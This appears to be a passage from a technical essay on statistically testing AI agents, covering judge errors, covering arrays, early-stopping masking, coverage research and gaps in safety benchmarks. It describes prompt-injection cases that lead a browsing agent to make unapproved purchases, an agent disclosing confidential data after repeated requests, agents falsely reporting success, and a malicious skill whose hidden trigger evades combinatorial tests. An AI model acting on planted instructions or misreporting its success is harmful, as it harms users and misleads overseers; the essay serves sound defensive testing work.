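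Judging many rows separately also produces false alarms. If each of 16 rows has a 5% chance of failing a good agent, the chance of at least one false failure is 56%. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when it runs many tests together.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on their benchmark typically takes nine complete passes for each version, or 4,500 runs, and that detecting a one-point improvement typically takes 36 passes.

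### Deciding whether a run failed

The calculations so far assume that the test oracle judges every run correctly. For agents, the oracle is usually a check on the final state, a set of rules about the trajectory, or another language model acting as a judge, and all three misjudge some runs.

A check on the final state compares a database, file or web page with the expected result. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual audit of such checks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The auditors found no false passes, but they found about 35 successful runs that the checks had marked as failures, mainly because a task was ambiguous or the agent had completed it in an unexpected way. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), web benchmarks' rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful.

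The expected result can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Even a correct check on the final state misses failures that are visible only in the trajectory. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gives the example of a support agent that refunds the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible. Kohl and colleagues use rules about trajectories to test an agent that investigates cloud computing faults. One rule requires the agent to look up how the system is built before it reads the error logs, since similar errors can have different causes in different systems.

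Mohammadi compared rules with language models on 100 correct support runs and 300 runs that each contained one planted fault:

| Oracle | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules about the trajectory | 67% | 0% |
| Language model that sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

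The result in the second row is weaker than it looks, because four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, and the model flagged those runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. The smaller model flagged almost everything, so it would have seemed the best of the four without the correct runs for comparison.

The rules caught every fault of four kinds but missed every fault of the other two, which were looking up the wrong information and adding an invented promise to the reply. An extra rule about the order of tools caught the wrong lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. The model that checked every step detected only 18% of the invented promises.

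Mohammadi calculates that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% even if 100 correct runs produced no false alarms. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the flagged runs would contain a fault.

Judges of web agents vary just as widely. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that one older judge accepted at least 45% of failed runs and another at least 22%. Their own judge accepted 1% to 8%. It writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement between people is a realistic limit for a judge, since the annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed on only 88.4% of their initial judgements.

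Runs in which an agent wrongly reports success are especially hard to judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five older language models on telling such runs from real successes in customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judging is easier with an answer key. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a model given the correct answers agreed with people on 48 of 50 results, although a judge that always answered "incorrect" would have agreed on 43.

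A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same trajectory. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model judge the same trajectories three times, and the success rate varied about as much as it did when the agent repeated its runs.

Oracle errors change the number of runs a tester needs. If a judge misses half of all failures, a 5% failure rate looks like 2.5%, and the tester needs 119 runs instead of 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct runs, 944 correct runs will produce about nine false failures. A person should therefore read the flagged trajectories and a sample of those that passed.

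### Finding the settings behind a failure

A failing row of the browsing agent's array has eight settings, which form 28 pairs and 56 triples, any of which could be the cause. In ordinary software, a tester can rule out every combination that also appears in a passing row. For an agent, one passing run rules out very little, because a combination that causes failures 30% of the time will often appear in runs that pass.

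The tester should first repeat the failing row to estimate its failure rate, then try follow-up rows that each change one factor. Suppose an agent makes unapproved purchases in 30% of runs of a row where no action requires approval and a comment contains hostile text. The tester creates eight follow-up rows, one for each factor, and runs each 14 times. If a change has no effect, the chance of seeing no unapproved purchases in 14 runs is 0.7%. If the only rows without failures are the one that requires approval and the one that moves the hostile text out of the comment, the failure probably requires both original settings.

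This takes 112 runs. If the original row failed only 5% of the time, 14 runs after an irrelevant change would all pass about half the time. The tester would need about 100 runs of each follow-up row, or 800 in total, to be as sure as in the first case.

Follow-up rows can mislead in other ways. If two combinations in the row can each cause the failure, removing one may not stop it. A replacement value may trigger a different fault, so it helps to try more than one. Constraints can also prevent a tester from changing one factor alone. For example, if the hostile text arrives by email, the tester can't switch off the email tool without also moving the text.

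Regression uses the runs the tester already has. It fits a formula that predicts the failure rate from the settings, and large coefficients point to likely causes. For the browsing agent, the formula needs 16 numbers, one for the default configuration and 15 for the other values. A 16-row array can determine at most 16 numbers, however often the tester repeats it, so the tester can't check whether the formula fits. Including the effects of all pairs would take more than 90 further numbers. Regression on a small array can therefore suggest likely causes only if the tester assumes that few settings matter, and the tester should confirm them with follow-up rows.

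Knowing the settings still doesn't show where in the run the failure began. Comparing a failed run with a successful one is of limited help, because the first difference usually comes very early. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "let me search" and the other with "let me check". The first eventually failed and the second succeeded, but the choice of "search" was not in itself a fault that anyone could correct.

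Rerunning the agent from different points in a failed run can narrow the search for the cause. If the agent fails in 30% of runs resumed after step 7 but 90% of those resumed after step 8, then step 8 made failure much more likely. Testing components separately can also help. In an example from Kohl and colleagues, an agent fails to book a flight and a hotel, and component tests could show whether the cause was a wrong password or a fully booked flight.

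### When an early stop hides the rest of the row

A row can test its combinations only if the run gets far enough to use them. Testers call it masking when a run stops before that point. For example, if the browsing agent refuses a task at the first step, it never reads the hostile comment further down the page.

Errors, like refusals, can make results vary between runs. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car entertainment systems. When the researchers ran six scenarios five times each, most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. The runs that reached a verdict agreed with each other.

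A run that stops early can look safe. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GreyZone* that an attack that never arrives, or a run that times out, doesn't show that the agent resisted. They record such runs separately from completed attacks that caused no violation. In one of their tests, an agent refused the first request for confidential information but disclosed it after the fifth, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass.

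Rosset and colleagues make a similar distinction when they score web agents. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right, the task counts as unfinished, but the agent keeps its marks for the steps it carried out. They also avoid letting one early mistake lower the marks for every later step.

More repeats help if only some runs stop early. If 40% of a row's runs stop before the agent reaches the hostile text, 59 runs provide about 35 useful tests, and the tester needs about 99 runs to get 59 useful tests. The tester should also report how many runs stopped early, since the failure rate among the remaining runs applies only when the agent reaches the hostile text.

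Repeating a run doesn't help if a combination of settings always stops the agent. Suppose the agent refuses every purchase on a forum, and one row of the 16-row array combines a forum, a purchase and hostile text in a comment. No other row pairs a forum with a comment or a purchase with a comment, so both pairs go untested. The tester needs to replace that row with two new ones, one with a forum, a comment and a different task, and one with a purchase, a comment and a different site.

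## Judging whether coverage is evidence of safety

Suppose the browsing agent's tester has repeated every row of an array, checked the oracle and replaced the rows that stopped early. The tester can then report that the tests covered every possible pair of settings. Low coverage would have been easier to interpret, because tests can't reveal a failure in a situation they never create. Researchers have studied for decades whether tests with higher coverage of ordinary software find more faults, and they still disagree.

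### Coverage and the number of tests

Comparing many sets of tests to see whether those with higher coverage detect more faults can be misleading, because larger sets do better on both measures. An extra test can't lower a set's coverage or undo a detection, so coverage and fault detection would rise together as sets grow, even if coverage itself contributed nothing.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of test suite size. They took five large Java programs, each with 628 to 7,947 developer-written tests, and drew 1,000 random sets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program's tests. For each of the 31,000 sets, they measured three kinds of code coverage and the share of planted faults that the tests detected. They calculated a rank correlation, which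 is 1 if sets with higher coverage always detect more faults and 0 if there is no relationship.

The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95 across test sets of all sizes, but every one was lower among sets of the same size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict better than statement coverage, because the same sets tended to score well on all of them.

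The link between coverage and fault detection was generally weaker when the researchers counted only faults in code that the tests had run, which measures how thoroughly the tests check that code. For the database HSQLDB, test sets with higher coverage did slightly worse on this measure. Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use coverage to find untested code, but not to treat it as a target.

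In the same year, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 250 Java projects. In projects whose tests ran more of the code, the tests also detected more planted faults, and accounting for the number of tests did not improve the prediction of how many faults they detected. Gopinath and Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding the number of tests fixed can mislead.

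One reason is that coverage varies little among random test sets of the same size. Sixteen random rows for the browsing agent would cover about 83% of the pairs on average, ignoring constraints, and most such sets would fall within about five percentage points of that. Comparing these sets could show whether 85% coverage is better than 81%, but random choice almost never produces a complete 16-row array, so the comparison could not show whether covering every pair is better than either.

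Another problem affects studies of whether a set of tests detects one particular fault. The usual correlation between a score and a yes/no outcome can't reach 1, and its maximum is low when nearly every set gives the same outcome. For example, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal a fault in the Closure compiler. A random tenth of the tests detects it 91% of the time, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.56, however good the score is. This problem doesn't apply directly to the 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which measured the share of many faults detected.

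Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether choosing tests for their coverage finds more faults than choosing the same number at random. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept only those that covered something new. They did this 100 times per fault. On average, the resulting sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size.

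The same experiment shows why complete coverage is a poor reason to stop testing. The researchers took test sets that detected a real fault and reduced them to smaller sets with the same coverage, and many of the smaller sets no longer detected the fault. Sets reduced so that they still detected the same planted faults usually detected the real one too. The best strategy was to add tests that increased coverage until it was complete, then add tests that detected more planted faults. A tester could do the same for an agent's harness.

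Coverage can also be a poor way to compare testing methods. In 2022 Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Fuzzers that covered more code generally found more bugs, but the ranking by coverage differed noticeably from the ranking by bugs found, so the fuzzer with the highest coverage was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

### Coverage of combinations

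Qin and colleagues' comparison of combinatorial measures shows that the value of coverage varies widely between programs. They report R², the share of the variation in fault detection that a measure accounts for. Coverage of triples had the highest average R² of the strengths they tried, at 0.59 across 32 test scenarios. Its R² was 0.95 in one scenario for the search program grep, but only 0.04 in one for the compression program gzip.

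Triples worked better than pairs because many sets soon cover almost all pairs, so their scores are similar. At higher strengths, there are so many combinations that every small set scores poorly.

Three features of the study make the average hard to apply to agents. The test sets ranged from 2 to 50 tests, so size may explain part of the relationship between coverage and fault detection. For BusyBox, Drupal and the Linux kernel, a test counted as detecting a fault if it included a combination already known to cause it, so part of the relationship follows from how detection was defined. Counting detections this way also assumes a perfect oracle and no chance variation.

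In some scenarios, Qin and colleagues used only 40%, 60% or 80% of the factors and excluded any faults that those factors could not reveal. Their results therefore show how well coverage predicts the detection of faults that the tester's listed factors can reveal. They can't show how much a tester misses by leaving out a factor. Such an omission was a serious weakness in the tests of NASA's Remote Agent.

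### The warning from neuron coverage

Machine learning researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks, with poor results. A neural network's code is mostly arithmetic with few branches, so a handful of inputs can run all of it. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons, or computing units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

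Other researchers soon wrote programs that generated tests to raise neuron coverage. A programmer writes a branch to handle a particular case, so a branch that no test takes usually means an untested case. This reasoning doesn't apply to neurons, because nobody assigns them cases to handle, and a neuron's activation can cross an arbitrary threshold without changing how the network treats an input.

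Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea in 2020. They modified existing programs that alter inputs to make a network misclassify them, adding a reward for activating more varied neurons. With higher neuron coverage, the tests found fewer defects, the inputs were less natural, and the wrong answers were concentrated in fewer categories.

Zenan Li and colleagues suggested in 2019 that earlier results looked promising because the test generators were searching for inputs that fool the network, and such a search finds errors whether or not coverage matters. As with size, errors are attributed to coverage when another factor could explain them. Shenao Yan and colleagues found in 2020 that coverage-guided methods were less effective than methods that calculate which changes to an input will most increase the network's error. Zhou Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with a larger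 network.

Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang offered a partial defence in 2023. Their measure is based on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs instead of a count of individual neurons. It tracked the diversity of test inputs well, and searches guided by it exposed more varied errors. These results support measuring a network's internal behaviour, but not the original analogy between neurons and branches.

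### An untested claim about agents

Bhardwaj, who also borrows from code coverage, formally claims that if one set of tests scores at least as high as another on all five AgentAssay measures, it should find at least as many different faults on average. It follows that two sets with equal scores should find equally many.

This claim can't hold in general. Suppose one tester runs every task twice and another runs every task 59 times, and the extra runs reveal no new tools, paths or states, so their coverage scores are the same. If the agent emails a stranger instead of the user in 5% of runs of one task, the first tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen and the second has about a 95% chance. Bhardwaj limits the claim to faults that meet "mild regularity conditions", which would have to exclude such cases.

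The experiment that the report presents as confirmation doesn't test the claim. It consists of 5,250 runs with five models. Bhardwaj reports the average length, cost and duration of a run, and that every run produced a complete record, but doesn't compare sets with different coverage or count the faults they found. The runs were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so the agents had little room to take different paths.

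Further experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation. A good experiment would plant faults in the prompts and tools of several agents, then compare test sets chosen for coverage with random sets that use the same number of runs. Without that comparison, researchers would again dispute whether coverage or the size of the test set explained the results.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

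Passing a safety benchmark shows only that an agent can handle the benchmark's cases. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what three such benchmarks miss. Their tool, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list sequences of tool calls that a user might trigger, identify where each could go wrong, and write test cases.

In one example, an agent receives a request to forward quarterly financial results to "the billing head". It searches the contacts, finds two matches, an employee and an outside contractor, and sends the results to the contractor. The failure requires no attacker. In a test with only one matching contact, the agent could use the same tools in the same order and pass.

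SafeAudit then uses a language model to write a rule to prevent the failure in each existing test case, and the researchers reduce these to a short list, usually of 7 to 20 rules. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and reruns the cases that are still unsafe after each addition. Any case that remains unsafe at the end counts as uncovered.

The researchers generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments, four from each benchmark. The table shows the range of uncovered shares across the four:

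| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

The paper's headline claim, that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour, holds in 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment.

More importantly, these are shares of the cases that SafeAudit generated, not of all the ways an agent could cause harm, which nobody can count. SafeAudit deliberately looks for gaps by having its language model discard cases that simple rules would block. The shares also depend heavily on the method of generating cases. In the health environment with GPT-4o mini, 70% of SafeAudit's cases stayed unsafe, compared with 20% when a language model wrote cases without the intermediate steps.

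The result also depends on the agent. In another test on five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the uncovered share was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers attribute GPT-5's low share partly to its skill at applying the rules to new cases. An unsafe case may therefore result from a weak model rather than a missing test.

The procedure can also underestimate the gaps, because it drops a case as soon as the agent handles it safely once. Suppose the rules have no effect on a case and the agent behaves unsafely in 90% of runs. The email environment has 12 rules, and the chance of 12 unsafe runs in a row is 28%, so SafeAudit would probably count the case as covered.

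In two environments, the researchers tried budgets of 10 to 100 cases. The uncovered share rose at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as diminishing returns. But a steady share doesn't mean the search is running out of failures. If 40% of cases are uncovered at budgets of both 50 and 100, the number of uncovered cases has doubled from 20 to 40. A tester needs to count new kinds of failure to see whether the gains are shrinking.

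To identify new kinds of failure, the researchers classify each failure by its cause, the step where it occurs and the detail that separates the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases were of a kind that the benchmark lacked. Plotting the number of such kinds against the budget would give a better idea of how much remains to be found.

### When someone searches for the gap

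An attacker can search for a rare failure that ordinary users would meet only by chance. Suppose the browsing agent makes unapproved purchases in 30% of runs of one row in a 64-row array, and never in the other rows. Users spread evenly over the rows would see the failure in about 0.5% of runs. An attacker who can reproduce the conditions in that row would succeed in 30% of attempts, and would have a 99% chance of at least one success in 13 attempts.

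The average failure rate is therefore the wrong figure to report for attacks. The attacker can often choose the site and the route by which planted text arrives, while the user chooses the approval mode and tools. For each choice of the user's settings, the tester should report the highest failure rate among the attacker's options. The example has 16 combinations of site type and text route. Showing that each fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 runs per combination without a failure, or 944 runs in total, for one choice of the other settings.

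Even those runs would provide little evidence about planted texts that the tester didn't try. An attacker can rewrite a text after every failure, as VeriGrey does.

Combinatorial testing can help against attackers when the tester can list the parts of an attack. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page and a visitor's browser runs it. Researchers including Bernhard Garn and Dimitris Simos of SBA Research treated the parts of an attack string as factors, such as the opening tag, the event that starts the code and the code itself. They generated strings from covering arrays and used them to break into deliberately vulnerable web applications made for training.

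Simos, Paris Kitsos and colleagues also used covering arrays in 2015 to look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. They examined an encryption circuit with a 128-bit input. This kind of Trojan stays inactive until certain input bits have certain values, and trying all 3.4 × 10^38 inputs is impossible. But if the trigger uses only eight bits, the random-row argument shows that some set of about 8,600 inputs activates every possible trigger. The tester still needs an oracle to detect when the Trojan becomes active.

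An attacker who expects such tests can use a longer trigger. Covering every 16-bit trigger takes at least 65,536 inputs, and covering every 64-bit trigger takes more than 10^19. NIST's interaction rule describes accidental faults, so it doesn't limit how many conditions an attacker can add.

The same trick could work against an agent. A malicious skill might contain an instruction that applies only when all eight of the browsing agent's factors have particular values. The instruction would then be active in only one of the 2,304 valid configurations, and a 64-row array tests at most 3% of those configurations. Reading the skill's instructions would be a better defence than running more rows.

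### How to state a coverage claim

"Our tests achieved 100% coverage" tells a reader almost nothing about an agent. A useful claim says what the tester varied, how often the tests ran, how the tester recognised failures and what the tests left out. Here is an invented example for the browsing agent, with a hostile instruction planted in every run:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Exact versions of the model and harness, with the dates of the tests |
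| Factors and values | The eight factors and their values, plus the 12 websites used for the four site types |
| Constraints | Two, which exclude 34 triples |
| Strength | All 1,238 possible triples, in 72 rows |
| Repeats | 14 runs per row, 1,008 in total |
| Reach | The planted instruction reached the model in 820 runs, which include 1,160 of the triples |
| Oracle | Automatic checks for unapproved purchases and emails to strangers, which caught 45 of 50 planted failures |
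| Result | No failures detected |
| Left out | Attacks by several routes at once, different orders of messages, and instructions rewritten after a failed attempt |

The checks detected no failures in 820 relevant runs, which puts the average rate of detectable failures in such runs below about 0.37%, with 95% confidence. The checks miss about one failure in ten, so the upper limit for all failures of these two kinds is closer to 0.41%. Each row had at most 14 runs, so the upper limit for any single row is 19% or higher.

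The last row of the table matters as much as the percentages. This claim doesn't cover the earlier theft by email, chat message and calendar note. It also doesn't cover an agent that leaks a file without buying anything or sending an email, because the oracle doesn't check for such leaks.

The claim also applies only to the tested version of the model. If the provider replaces the model, the tester can reuse the array but has to repeat the runs before quoting a failure rate for the new version.
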